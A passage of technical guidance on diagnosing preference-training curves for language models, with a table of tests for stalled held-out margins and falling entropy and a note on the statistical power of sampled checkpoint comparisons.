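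| Held-out margins stall while training margins rise | The model is memorising; it has learned what the pairs can teach; or noisy held-out labels are hiding progress | Compare answers from the start of the stall with later ones, on training prompts and on new prompts | Gains only on training prompts suggest memorisation; no gains on either suggest stopping; gains on both suggest a problem with the held-out pairs |
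| Entropy turns down | The model is settling on good answers, or collapsing into a few phrases | Sample about ten answers per prompt, score them, and count repeated phrases and distinct answers | Less variety with steady or better quality suggests settling; a fall in both suggests collapse |

The first test would have distinguished Razin and colleagues' filtered and unfiltered Gemma-2B-IT runs, whose curves looked alike even though refusals rose in one and fell in the other. The last test would have protected the agent run whose entropy collapsed just before its success rate doubled.

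A sampled test that finds no change still needs an error bar. If each checkpoint answers a different set of 100 prompts and the success rate is near 50%, a test at the usual 5% significance threshold would detect a real drop of ten percentage points less than a third of the time. If both checkpoints answer the same 100 prompts and get the same result on 80% of them, the test would detect the drop about 63% of the time.
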